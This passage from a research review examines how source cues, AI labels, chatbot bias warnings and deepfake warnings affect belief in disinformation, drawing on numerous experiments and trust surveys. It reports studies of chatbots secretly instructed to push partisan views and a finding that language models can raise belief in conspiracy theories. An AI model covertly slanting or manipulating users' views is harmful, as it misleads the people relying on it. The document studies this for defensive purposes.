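Other campaigns impersonate trusted outlets. In September 2024 the US government seized domains that Russian agencies had used in an operation called Doppelganger. The operators had built realistic copies of Western news websites, including the BBC's, and filled them with false stories about the war in Ukraine.

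In the model, this kind of disguise can make a claim much more persuasive. With the starting values used earlier for Dr Rivett, belief in a claim rises from 30% to only 39% if the reader knows the author is a source they trust at 0.2, but to 79% if they mistake the author for the BBC and trust it at 0.8. The second reader trusts the BBC the right amount but has misidentified the author.

Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025), in *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, measured how much a false attribution helps a message. They showed each of 2,580 WhatsApp users in the UK a mocked-up message about climate change or voter identification. The news was true or false, and had either no source or the BBC News logo and a link.

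The BBC's name raised the message's credibility by 0.25 points on a scale from 0 to 4, or about 0.2 standard deviations. It also made people more likely to stay silent and less likely to ask the sender for more information. That matters on WhatsApp because encryption prevents the platform from checking messages, so other users are the main people who could object. An apparent increase in sharing was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made.

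People responded to false messages with the BBC's name much as they did to true ones. This sounds worse than it is, because they had trouble telling true from false anyway. The false climate message said that the Sun's natural cycle would cool the Earth by 2°C this century, and the true one said 0.1 to 0.2°C. Few people could tell which figure was right without looking it up. Readers depend heavily on the source for claims like these, and a forger can exploit that.

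The effect was still much smaller than the model's 40-point gap, partly because Vaccari and colleagues compared the BBC with no source at all, and people tend to give unnamed sources the benefit of the doubt. For a campaign, the more relevant comparison is between the BBC's name and its own. Passing off a Kremlin story as the BBC's should gain more than 0.25 points if readers would have discounted the story under the Kremlin's name.

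An invented local newspaper is easier to defend than a copy of the BBC because no real newspaper will complain about it. It can't borrow a real outlet's reputation, but it also has no bad record. Whether this helps depends on how readers treat unfamiliar outlets. Respondents to Pennycook and Rand's survey said they distrusted such outlets, but participants in Kim and colleagues' experiments found headlines from invented outlets fairly believable until they saw a low rating.

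*Blurring the Source* describes information laundering, in which a false story starts with a disreputable source and passes through increasingly mainstream channels until its origin is no longer visible. Nassetta and Gross mention RT reports that other websites repost in turn, until one looks like an American outlet's own article. If no website along the way checks the story, the last version is no more reliable than RT's. A reader who assumes that the last website did its own reporting will then trust the story too much, even if they judge RT's reliability accurately.

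Chains like this do not require a conspirator at every step. In 2018 a video of a BBC-style newsreader announcing a nuclear war spread widely on WhatsApp. A company had made it to see how its clients would react to a disaster. The original carried a notice that it was fiction, but the notice was missing from the copies.

### Fake Americans and friendly influencers

Campaigns also create fake personas. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) describes how Russia's Internet Research Agency set up accounts on several platforms long before the 2016 US election and tracked their comments, likes and reposts to see what worked. After the election, its accounts promoted hostility to Donald Trump among left-leaning users. An operator who poses as an American avoids the suspicion people have of foreigners who comment on their domestic politics. Several accounts run by the same operator can also look like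 independent sources, although they should count as one.

A campaign that hides its source may still change no one's mind. Eady and colleagues found that exposure to the Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016 had no discernible effect on attitudes or behaviour. *From Panic to Policy* (2024) notes that researchers have reached no consensus on how effective foreign propaganda is, and argues that foreign governments probably understand its effects no better than researchers do.

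Real people with their own audience may be more persuasive. In *Foreign influencer operations* (Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly, 2026), more than 8,500 Americans spent four minutes on a working imitation of TikTok. Some feeds included real videos by influencers who praise China, some included videos from Chinese state media, and others had only unrelated material. Most participants could skip any video.

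The influencers made people more favourable to China and improved opinions of its economy, culture and political system. State media made people angrier and, among those who were free to skip, less favourable to China. Each extra minute of influencer videos raised favourability by about 0.1 points on a four-point scale, and each extra minute of state media lowered it by 0.05. Neither affected whether people would sign a petition condemning the Chinese government over Tiananmen.

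Viewers may have discounted the state's videos and trusted the influencers, but the videos also differed in content. The successful influencer videos mostly showed modern cities, electric cars and infrastructure, while the state media videos that did worst criticised the United States or displayed Chinese power. Americans might dislike those videos regardless of who made them. Incerti and colleagues chose realistic videos knowing that they would be unable to separate the effect of the messenger from that of the message, which would require attributing the same video to each source.

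The influencers in this study were not necessarily working for China. Incerti and colleagues selected them based on what they posted, and estimated that the typical account earned $400 to $800 a month from its videos. Some may like the country, or have found that praising it attracts viewers. A "state-controlled" label would be wrong for them, and the government may benefit from their work without being secretly involved in it.

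Every participant had agreed in advance that they might see content from the Chinese government, but the influencers were still persuasive. A general warning that some videos may be propaganda seems to offer little protection if viewers can't tell which ones.

### What happens after exposure

Once a platform or a government has identified a hidden source, it can tell the audience. Arnold, Reckendorf and Wintersieck (2021), in *Source alerts can reduce the harms of foreign disinformation*, tested this in October 2020, just before the US presidential election. They showed 1,483 Americans political memes, based on real disinformation, from accounts with invented names. Some memes came with an alert such as "Determined by Twitter to be a Russian government account". Others came with an alert that mentioned a foreign government without naming it.

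| Readers | "Foreign government" alert | "Russian government" alert |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, Twitter | −26.4% | −23.2% |
| Republicans, Twitter | −16.8% | −8.3% (uncertain) |
| Democrats, Facebook | no reliable change | −18.6% |
| Republicans, Facebook | no reliable change | no reliable change |

*Change in the estimated probability that a reader called the meme's claims true, compared with readers who saw no alert.*

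Both alerts also made Twitter users of either party less willing to "like" the memes, but had no such effect on Facebook users. It is unclear why the platforms differed. The Twitter results for Republicans come from only about 150 people divided among three versions, so the exact figures are unreliable.

These effects are larger than any Betzer and colleagues found with Twitter's ordinary tags, probably partly because the alerts had a red symbol and were easier to see. The alerts also revealed worse behaviour than a tag on *Global Times*, which shows that a government owns the newspaper. They showed that people running accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary Americans had been lying about who they were. Readers can hold that deception against an account even if they have no strong opinion of Russia.

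But the alerts appeared together with the memes. Real campaigns are usually exposed months or years later, when people may have forgotten which account they got an idea from. A study of X is one of the few to measure the effects of exposing a campaign outside an experiment.

In November 2025, X began showing on each profile the country or region the account seemed to operate from. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, followed 8,200 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be in the United States. X listed half of them as in the United States and half as elsewhere. The researchers compared how the two groups' activity changed from the seven weeks before the disclosure to the 14 weeks after it. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a busy week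 of political news, so it is much more informative than the figures on Twitter's labels.

The exposed accounts posted 13.1% less than they would have if they had followed the other group's trend. The drop was 29.2% for accounts in Africa and 24.4% for those in Asia, with little or no change for those in Europe. Chuai and colleagues point out that an American who has moved abroad and not updated a profile is more likely to be in Europe or Canada, so the pattern suggests that mostly accounts misrepresenting themselves cut back. By the time the researchers checked, X had suspended 3% of the exposed accounts and 0.3% of the others. The researchers could not tell when the suspensions happened, but there were probably too few to explain the whole decline.

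After disclosure, reposts and replies per post fell by only an estimated 1.2%, with a plausible range from a 6.7% fall to a 4.6% rise. Total engagement with the exposed accounts fell by 14.2%, mainly because they posted less. Disclosure therefore reduced how much of the accounts' material people saw, but there is no sign that it made people discount what they did see.

That may be because few of them knew, since X put the location on the profile page, which people seldom open before they reply to a post or share it. Replies that pointed out a false location became more common after the change but stayed rare. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of belief, because someone who discovers that an account is falsely posing as American may reply to mock it. The finding is therefore consistent with Betzer and colleagues' explanation for Twitter's tags, but it doesn't show how readers would respond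 to a location displayed beside every post.

Many of the exposed accounts may have had no connection to foreign governments. Before the disclosure, they posted more scams, cryptocurrency promotion and misleading content than the genuine American accounts, but did not lean further to the left or right. The accounts that had posted most about cryptocurrency cut their activity by 25.7%, compared with 13% for the rest. Scammers have an obvious reason to stop once victims can see that a supposedly American account is run from abroad, while a government employee with a quota of posts to fill might carry on.

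The effect of exposing paid influencers is harder to assess. In September 2024 US prosecutors accused two RT employees of secretly channelling nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company, soon identified as Tenet Media, which published videos by popular right-wing commentators. Several commentators said they had not known where the money came from. There seems to be no published study of whether the indictment reduced viewers' trust in the commentators or belief in what they had already said.

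Earlier experiments suggest that the effect will be modest. Viewers of a political commentator usually share the commentator's opinions and have other reasons for them, like the people who already doubted vaccines before they read about George Davis. A commentator who did not know about the money can also say, with some justification, that it did not affect their views. News of secret Russian funding might still hurt a commentator more than an ordinary conflict of interest would, especially if viewers hear it from someone on their own side.

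The operators can also start again under a new name within minutes. Among the accounts that X exposed, activity fell by 21.8% for those that had previously changed their usernames and by 8.3% for those that had not. Chuai and colleagues warn that activity across X may not have fallen as much as it did on these accounts, and some of the people behind them may have moved to other accounts or platforms, where users don't yet have a reason to distrust them.

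## AI-generated text, chatbots and deepfakes

Influence campaigns used to need people to write posts for their invented personas, but language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of that writing. One common response is to require labels on AI-generated material. Such a label gives readers less information about the source than the name of a government or an account's real location. It shows how a message was made, but not who made it or why, and an honest charity may use the same chatbot as a Russian agency.

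How much readers should discount a message labelled as AI-generated therefore depends on how often they think AI gets such things wrong, compared with whoever would otherwise have written it.

### Labels on AI-written text

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some that a human policy expert did, and some were told nothing about the author. All participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

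The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Messages with the AI label raised it by 1.04 points less than messages with the human label and 0.11 points more than messages with no label. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The labels also did not reliably change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

People noticed these labels, unlike Twitter's state-media tags. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed AI had written the message, and of those who saw the human label, 89.3% believed a person had.

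The study was large enough to rule out a big effect. Compared with no label, the AI label could plausibly have reduced a message's persuasive effect by up to 1.73 points, which is less than a fifth of that effect. A human expert label may have a slight advantage over an AI label, since the gap between them grew to 1.82 points, a borderline result, when the researchers excluded people who had not believed the label they saw. Older participants also responded less to messages labelled as AI-written than to those labelled as human-written. But a labelling law would leave human writing unlabelled, so Gallegos and colleagues consider the comparison with no label more relevant to policy.

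Few people had firm views on the policies. In older persuasion experiments, the source mattered most to people without an existing opinion, so a label should have had a good chance of making a difference here. However, the label described the AI as an expert, which gave readers little reason to distrust it. The messages also relied on evidence and reasoning that readers could judge without trusting the author.

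A plainer label did have an effect in a British study, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025). The study used a probability sample of 3,861 people, meaning that everyone in the population studied had a known chance of selection. They all read an article, laid out like a BBC News page, about universal basic income, a proposal to pay everybody a regular sum. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the words "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence."

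The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. It also made people less interested in learning about the policy, but had no reliable effect on their support for it or on their general concern about misinformation.

People found the labeled article less accurate but were no less inclined to support the policy it described. Support for a basic income also depends on people's values and existing views about welfare, and a small doubt about an article does not undermine most of its arguments. If support fell by a quarter of a point for every point of perceived accuracy lost, the label would have reduced support by only 0.04 points, which even a study of this size could easily miss.

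The British study also lacked a control group that read nothing about basic income, so it can't show how much the article changed support, or whether there was any change for the label to undo. Gallegos and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring support twice, so their study is better evidence on persuasion.

Some participants in the British study first read a short explanation of how people use AI to produce news articles. Wang and colleagues expected the explanation to strengthen the label's effect on perceived accuracy, but it weakened that effect. When they ran the study in mid-2024, just over half of the people they asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI or weren't sure. If unfamiliarity made the label seem more alarming, the label's effect may have shrunk since then.

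Readers may also misunderstand what a label means. Altay and Gilardi found that people distrusted headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true or written by a person, because they assumed that AI had produced the whole story. A journalist who used AI only to tidy a paragraph could unfairly lose credibility.

### Labels on how an image was made, or on whether it misleads

Knowing that AI produced something matters much more for a photograph than for an argument. An argument for paying student athletes is no stronger or weaker because a machine wrote it. But an apparent photograph of an arrest is evidence only if a camera recorded the arrest, so learning that AI generated it should remove most of its value as evidence.

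*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on actual AI-generated images that journalists or fact-checkers had already found misleading. Each of 7,579 Americans saw one social media post, said whether they would share or otherwise engage with it, did an unrelated task and then rated their belief in the post's main claims. Some labels described how the image was made, some warned that it was false or could mislead, and some did both.

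| What the label conveyed | Experiment | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Generated with AI | First | −0.14 |
| Altered, manipulated or fabricated | First | −0.27 |
| False, after review by fact-checkers | First | −0.23 |
| Generated with AI and could mislead | Second | −0.34 |
| Edited or digitally altered and could mislead | Second | −0.28 |

*In standard deviations, compared with people who saw the same posts without a label.*

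All of these labels reduced belief, but the one that mentioned only AI had the smallest effect in the first experiment. Its effect was reliably smaller than that of the "manipulated" label, but not reliably different from that of the "false" label. Labels that mentioned only AI also had little effect on whether people said they would engage with a post. In the second experiment, a label with both kinds of information worked well, though no better than expected from the separate effects of its two parts.

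Even the label that mentioned only AI was useful in this study, because every image was misleading. Most AI-generated images online are presumably not meant to deceive, so a label that made people doubt all of them would not improve discernment. A warning that an image could mislead avoids this problem, but someone has to check the image first, which usually takes longer than labeling it as AI-generated. Platforms can add AI labels automatically if the software that made the content leaves a detectable mark.

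General doubts about AI may not help people much in judging a particular claim. In a 2025 study, Spearing and colleagues warned people that AI was an unreliable source before they read a misleading AI-generated article. The warning reduced their trust in AI-generated information but did not measurably reduce their reliance on the article. A correction after the article did reduce reliance, and the warning and correction together worked best. The study could not show that the correction worked better than the warning, but it might, because someone who knows that AI makes mistakes still doesn't know whether a particular article contains one.

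### Telling people that a chatbot is biased

A chatbot is a source in a fuller sense than a label on an article, because people can ask it questions and argue with its answers. Experiments have found that conversations with chatbots can change political opinions and reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Many of these experiments took place before chatbots became a partisan issue in the United States. Donald Trump and Elon Musk have since called AI "woke", and some left-wing organisers have urged people to stop using ChatGPT.

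In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested whether accusations of this kind make a chatbot less persuasive. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each exchanged three rounds of messages with ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to argue for the economists' view without making anything up.

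Before the conversation, some participants read that AI systems may be biased, without being told in which direction. Others read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party, with Republicans reading about left-wing material and Democrats about right-wing material. A stronger version also described political donations and remarks by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and showed a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party.

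Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the warning about training data and by 0.86 after the stronger version, so the two warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. The share of people who completely abandoned the belief fell from 34.4% without a warning to 22.1% with the stronger one. The general warning about bias had no measurable effect.

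Knowing that a source may be biased is of little use to a reader who doesn't know the direction of the bias. If the chatbot is biased towards the other party, it might make the same argument whether or not the argument was sound, which is what a high value of *a* means in Bovens and Hartmann's model. The details about Altman seem to have added little to this.

Even the stronger warning left nearly three-quarters of the chatbot's effect in place. Ecker and colleagues removed 62% of a claim's effect by revealing Dr Rivett's funding, but their readers had only Rivett's assertion that the drug worked. ChatGPT gave reasons, which people could find convincing even if they distrusted it.

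In the conversations, people who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more. DiGiuseppe and Robison interpret this as motivated reasoning, provoked by a perceived political opponent.

Their results allow a more charitable reading. Questioning an adviser more closely after learning that the adviser may be biased is sensible, and it would also look argumentative in a transcript. The warnings also reduced persuasion both when the mistaken belief matched the party's usual position and when it didn't, for example among Republicans who favoured rent control. If people had mainly been defending their party's policies, the effect should have been larger when the two matched.

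Whatever the reason, the warnings left people further from the expert view. DiGiuseppe and Robison used only real facts and photographs in the warnings, and the chatbot was arguing for what most economists believe. The same warning would presumably protect people from a misleading chatbot, but it would not help them tell which kind they were using. A preliminary study by Costello and colleagues found that language models could increase belief in conspiracy theories as effectively as they could reduce it.

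People who read the stronger warning were also less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again, and trusted chatbots slightly less in general. A politician who calls a chatbot biased may therefore protect supporters' mistaken beliefs from later corrections, even on subjects the politician never mentioned.

### Noticing the bias without being told

People who work out for themselves that a chatbot is biased may not get the same protection. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk to a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had secretly instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants discussed little-known topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. In another, they played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare,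 public safety and services for veterans.

The biased chatbots changed many people's choices, even when the bias opposed their own party. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal one raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut the share for public safety by 6.6.

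Afterwards, 54% of the people who had used a biased chatbot recognised that it was biased. They seem to have been influenced as much as everyone else.

The ChatGPT experiment, which this result seems to contradict, is much stronger evidence on whether knowing about a bias helps. DiGiuseppe and Robison chose at random who got a warning, whereas Fisher and colleagues compared people who happened to notice the bias with people who didn't. Some conversations may have been more one-sided than others, which would have made the bias easier to spot and perhaps more influential. That could hide a real benefit of noticing. Only about 50 people in each party noticed, and Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that they may have had too few participants to find a difference.

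Timing might also matter. The warned participants knew about the bias before ChatGPT's first message, whereas Fisher and colleagues asked about it only after both tasks. Some people may not have considered the possibility until then. In the dead-fish experiment, too, what readers learned about a source affected their beliefs only if they learned it early.

The biased chatbots seem to have persuaded people mostly through what they emphasized. They used much the same techniques as the neutral one, but the conservative version talked more about safety and the sacrifices of veterans. Someone who notices this can't correct for it just by doubting each statement, since the statements may be true. They would have to think of what the chatbot left out, which is hard on an unfamiliar topic.

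The most recent experiment used a much newer model, GPT 5.1, as a fact-checker. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, had 705 Americans rate their trust in political headlines, ask a chatbot about them and rate them again. One chatbot had instructions to take a left-wing view and searched only left-leaning outlets, and the other was its right-wing counterpart. Participants saw examples of the outlets beforehand, such as The Guardian for the left-wing chatbot and Breitbart for the right-wing one, and coloured badges in the answers marked each source as left or right.

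The chatbots raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones, even among people on the opposite political side. When a headline was far from people's own views, a chatbot that seemed equally far from those views was less effective at raising trust in true headlines, but no less effective at lowering trust in false ones.

These participants had plenty of clues to the chatbots' leanings but mostly followed the chatbots anyway. A list of outlets may put people off less than a paragraph on how the chatbot favours the other party, and it can even reassure sceptical readers because they can check the sources. But people also changed their trust in headlines when the chatbot's answer was wrong or inconclusive, so they were not checking carefully enough to catch its mistakes. He and colleagues think chatbots could correct false claims on a large scale but could also discredit true ones.

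### Fake confessions

A deepfake is an AI-generated or AI-altered video, image or recording that appears to show someone doing or saying something they did not. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger found that political deepfakes were about as credible as the same kind of misinformation in text or audio.

A warning about a deepfake should have a stronger effect than a label on AI-written text. Readers can still weigh an argument if they doubt its author, but a deepfake of a confession is no evidence of guilt. A viewer who is sure a video is fake should go back to what they believed before watching it.

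Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, found in three experiments that many people were still influenced by a deepfake video after being warned that it was fake. In the first experiment, 75 Americans read that a video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video" and then watched it. It looked like secret footage of an invented local official, John Carter, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Another 100 people watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the admission.

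Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 for "definitely not" to 3 for "definitely yes", with 0 labelled "impossible to say". The average was 0.87 among people who had seen the deepfake with its warning and −0.40 in the comparison group. Of those who got the warning, 52 agreed the video was fake. Their average was also 0.87, and just over half of them used the video's content to explain why they thought Carter was guilty.

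The second experiment, with 275 people, added a genuine video with the same script and a general warning that deepfakes exist.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Warning about this video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake confession | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Genuine confession | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

*Average rating of Carter's guilt. It was −0.29 among people who could not hear the admission.*

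The specific warning helped, removing about 63% of the deepfake's effect on ratings of guilt, but a fake confession should have no effect. The general warning reduced ratings of guilt by nearly as much, although it did not make people any more likely to think the video was a deepfake. It also made them less sure of Carter's guilt when the confession was genuine, so Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings.

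A third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, used a different video, in which a vegan influencer admitted that somebody had seen her eating meat. Half of the 30 people who got a warning and agreed that the video was fake still relied on it to conclude that she had eaten a burger.

It may be too strong to say that these viewers "knew it was fake". They rated how likely the video was to be a deepfake, and those who answered only "maybe yes" seem to have counted as believing the warning. Someone who thinks a confession is probably fake still has a reason to be a little suspicious of Carter.

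Carter and the story about him were also invented for the experiment. Participants had almost no other information about him, so some may have treated the video as part of the plot. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out, though no participant's written explanation suggested it. With a real official, viewers would have other evidence, including the official's denial.

People's explanations also suggest that they didn't rely much on the warning. Of the viewers in the first experiment who agreed that the video was fake, 42% cited the warning and 62% cited something in the video, such as a visual flaw. In the third experiment, the figures were 20% and 80%. Viewers apparently preferred to judge for themselves, which will become harder as the flaws disappear. The warning did not name whoever had identified the fake, and more viewers might have been persuaded by a source they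 trusted.

### Discrediting a person who never spoke

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tried to strengthen a warning by also discrediting the person in the video. In each, 1,250 people in the UK read about a hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. Some first read a warning that the video was a deepfake and its content probably false.

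In the first experiment, the witness had either a British or an Indian accent, because earlier studies had found that listeners trust foreign accents less. People instead found the Indian-accented version more reliable. This may be because British listeners notice flaws more easily in an artificial voice with a familiar accent.

In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The unflattering introduction and the warning each made people less likely to think Whittaker was guilty. But the warning helped less when people already distrusted the witness, and the two together removed only about half of the video's effect.

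Bovens and Hartmann's model predicts this overlap. Suppose a viewer initially gives the accusation a 30% chance of being true, trusts the doctor at 0.8 and the socialite at 0.2, and takes the warning to mean that there is a 30% chance the video is genuine. The model treats a faked witness as one who would make the accusation half the time, whether or not it was true. Without the warning, belief should be 79% for the doctor and 39% for the socialite. With it, belief should be 41% and 33%. The warning reduces belief in the doctor's accusation much more than in the socialite's because the viewer already had little trust in the socialite.

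Based on these figures, though, the two together should have removed nearly all of the video's effect, but they removed only half. Spearing and colleagues suggest that the accusation filled a gap in the story because nobody else had said who was driving, much as the paint and gas filled a gap in the warehouse story.

Attacking the character of the person shown in a deepfake would be a bad way to counter real ones, because that person is usually a victim and would be punished for something they never said. Spearing and colleagues used this attack to study how warnings work. They did not test discrediting the people who make deepfakes, which would be fairer and might work better.

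### Damage to politicians' reputations

A deepfake can also harm a politician without convincing many people that it is real. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), by Michael Hameleers and three colleagues, reports a 2021 experiment with more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Petrova (2026) describes the results in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. Americans saw a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, sympathising with the rioters who had broken into the US Capitol. Dutch participants saw a deepfake of Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme speech against immigration.

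People in both countries found the deepfakes much less believable than genuine speeches, but still thought less of the politicians after watching the deepfakes. Opinions fell most among people who had supported the politician. This effect had mostly disappeared by the end of the week, and the videos did not change what Americans thought about the riot.

*Beyond Credibility* (2025), an experiment with 802 people, found similar immediate harm. Viewers rated a deepfake of a politician low in credibility, but it still gave them a false impression and made them think worse of the politician. A cruder fake with the same message also misled people.

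One explanation is that a vivid video leaves a bad feeling that viewers don't connect with their judgement of whether it was real. But the averages don't prove that the same people disbelieved the video and thought less of the politician. If four in five viewers dismissed a video and the fifth was shocked by it, the video's average credibility rating would be low and the politician's average rating would still fall. To check this, researchers would have to compare each person's two answers, as Clark and Lewandowsky did. Supporters of Pelosi or Buma also had the most regard to lose if they believed the video, so the larger fall among them fits either explanation.

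Fact-checks shown after the videos made people believe the videos even less, but did not repair the politicians' reputations. This may be partly because, according to Petrova, the fact-checks answered the statements in the videos point by point. Showing that an anti-immigrant speech is factually wrong does little for the reputation of a politician who supposedly gave it. Buma needed a clear statement that he had never said any of it.

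The videos were also made with 2021 technology. They used voice actors, had some visible glitches, and showed the politicians saying things that were wildly out of character. A better fake with a more plausible script would probably deceive more people, and it isn't clear that the harm would fade as quickly.

### What labelling laws require

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its Article 50 requires anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake image, recording or video to disclose "that the content has been artificially generated or manipulated". The Act set this duty to begin in August 2026. The California AI Transparency Act, passed in September 2024, provides for "clear, conspicuous" disclosures on AI-generated images, video and audio. California later postponed the law's start from January to August 2026.

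Both laws concern how content is made, not whether it misleads. Evidence from Wittenberg and colleagues suggests that labels disclosing only the use of AI will reduce belief in misleading images, but less than labels that also include a warning. Lawmakers have a reason to accept the smaller effect, because a duty to disclose the use of AI applies equally to everyone, whereas a duty to mark content as misleading would require someone to decide what misleads. Labels also let people know what they are looking at, which may be worthwhile even if it doesn't change their opinions.

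The labels people see online may work less well than the ones in experiments. Spearing and colleagues kept their warning on the screen by itself for at least five seconds before the video began. A small line of text under a post might go as unnoticed as Twitter's state-media tags.

Clark and Lewandowsky argue that labels are not enough for harmful deepfakes and that governments and platforms should consider removing or prohibiting them. Removal protects people who haven't yet seen the video. But mistakenly removing a genuine video does more harm than mislabelling it. If a platform removes a real recording of a politician taking a bribe, it hides evidence that viewers could still have judged for themselves under a false label. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, two-thirds of the people who watched a genuine video of a confession with a false deepfake warning still concluded from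 it that the person confessing was guilty.

Neither approach works unless somebody identifies the fake. An advertising agency or a broadcaster can be expected to label its own AI content, but the operators of a covert campaign will not. Platforms have to find that material themselves, and if they label only some of it, people may assume that anything without a label is genuine.

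## Surveys of trust and the cost of general distrust

Warnings about fake videos and unreliable sources reach an audience that already distrusts much of the news, though the measured level of distrust depends on the question. The Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, asks whether people trust news most of the time. Only a quarter of Americans said yes in its 2026 survey, according to Newsroom America's *Trust in US news falls to all-time low* (2026). Gallup asks about trust in the mass media, and its latest figure is 33%, according to Fischer's *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (2026). But Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026) reports that 62% had at least some trust in information from national news organisations.

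| Survey and subject | All Americans | Left or Democrats | Right or Republicans | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute, news most of the time | 25% | 32% | 15% | −5 points |
| Gallup, mass media | 33% | 50% | 22% | +5 points |
| Pew, national news organisations | 62% | 73% | 50% | +6 points |
| Pew, local news organisations | 75% | 81% | 69% | +5 points |
| Pew, social media sites | 38% | 40% | 37% | +1 point |

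The levels differ mainly because it is easier to have "some" trust than to trust news most of the time. Timing may explain why the surveys also seem to disagree about whether trust is rising. Gallup and Pew interviewed people in September 2026, while the Reuters Institute published its report in June. In Pew's series, trust in national news fell from 67% in March 2025 to 56% that September, then recovered to 62%. An earlier survey could have measured trust after the fall but before the recovery.

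Republicans account for much of the change in trust. Their trust in national news organisations was 70% in 2016, 35% in 2021 and 53% in March 2025. The 2025 figure was 13 points higher than six months earlier, before Donald Trump returned to office. David Bauder of the Associated Press reported that a Pew researcher found it hard to tell how much of that rise came from the change of administration. News organisations can hardly have become so much more accurate in six months, so the ratings probably also reflect how people feel about whoever is in power. Saad (2026), in *U.S. Media Trust*, likewise attributes Gallup's latest rise mainly to Republicans, whose trust went from 8% to 22%.

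The ranking of outlets by trust changes less. YouGov (2026) asked Americans about 48 outlets and found that the most and least trusted outlets had changed little from previous years, although many had lost trust and the parties still disagreed. Trust in a single outlet can change quickly, however. In the Reuters Institute's survey, trust in Fox News and CBS News fell by 10 points each, to 33% and 38%, while trust in the public broadcaster NPR rose slightly to 44%.

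Across the 48 markets the Reuters Institute covers, 37% of people trust the news. Trust fell most in the Philippines, by 10 points to 28%, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *Fewer Filipinos believe the news, and the drop is the steepest* (2026).

### Trust in chatbots

People trust AI less than they trust the news. In the same Reuters Institute report, a fifth of people worldwide said they trusted answers from AI chatbots, but only 6% did in the UK, according to Press Gazette. One in ten people worldwide used chatbots for news each week. Low trust may partly explain the low use, but people who have never tried a chatbot for news may also have little reason to trust one.

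In a 2026 survey by Pew Research Center, three-quarters of Americans who didn't use chatbots said that doubts about accuracy were a major or minor reason. In a 2025 Pew survey, a third of Americans who got news from chatbots found it difficult to tell what was true, 24% found it easy and 42% weren't sure.

Some distrust of chatbots was justified. Pew Research Center also described a study in which 45% of 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity had at least one significant problem. Those versions are now out of date, so the figure is a poor guide to current chatbots. Stated distrust also does not prevent people from being persuaded, since participants in the experiment with openly partisan fact-checking chatbots mostly followed the chatbots' answers anyway.

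### What a trust rating can predict

Trust ratings of particular outlets predict fairly well which outlets' stories people will find more believable, as Dias and colleagues' comparison of publishers and headlines showed. They are much worse at predicting how far a particular story will change somebody's mind. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, that also depends on how plausible the claim already seemed and how likely an unreliable outlet would be to make it regardless of whether it was true. Survey questions about trust measure neither of these, and readers who don't notice an outlet's name can't apply their rating of it.

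Questions about "the media" are even less useful, because nobody reads the media as a whole. In one of the five experiments in *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), only 23% of the comparison group agreed that they trusted the media, but 44% believed a news report about a politician's offensive remark, although the report didn't name an outlet. Evidently, many people can believe a particular story even when few say they trust the media in general.

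### One false belief against nine true ones

The main objection to spreading distrust is that most of what people read is true. Suppose someone reads 100 claims, 90 of them true, and believes 70% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. That person holds 63 true beliefs and four false ones. If a warning lowers both rates by ten percentage points, the person believes 54 true claims and three false ones, so the warning has removed one false belief and nine true ones.

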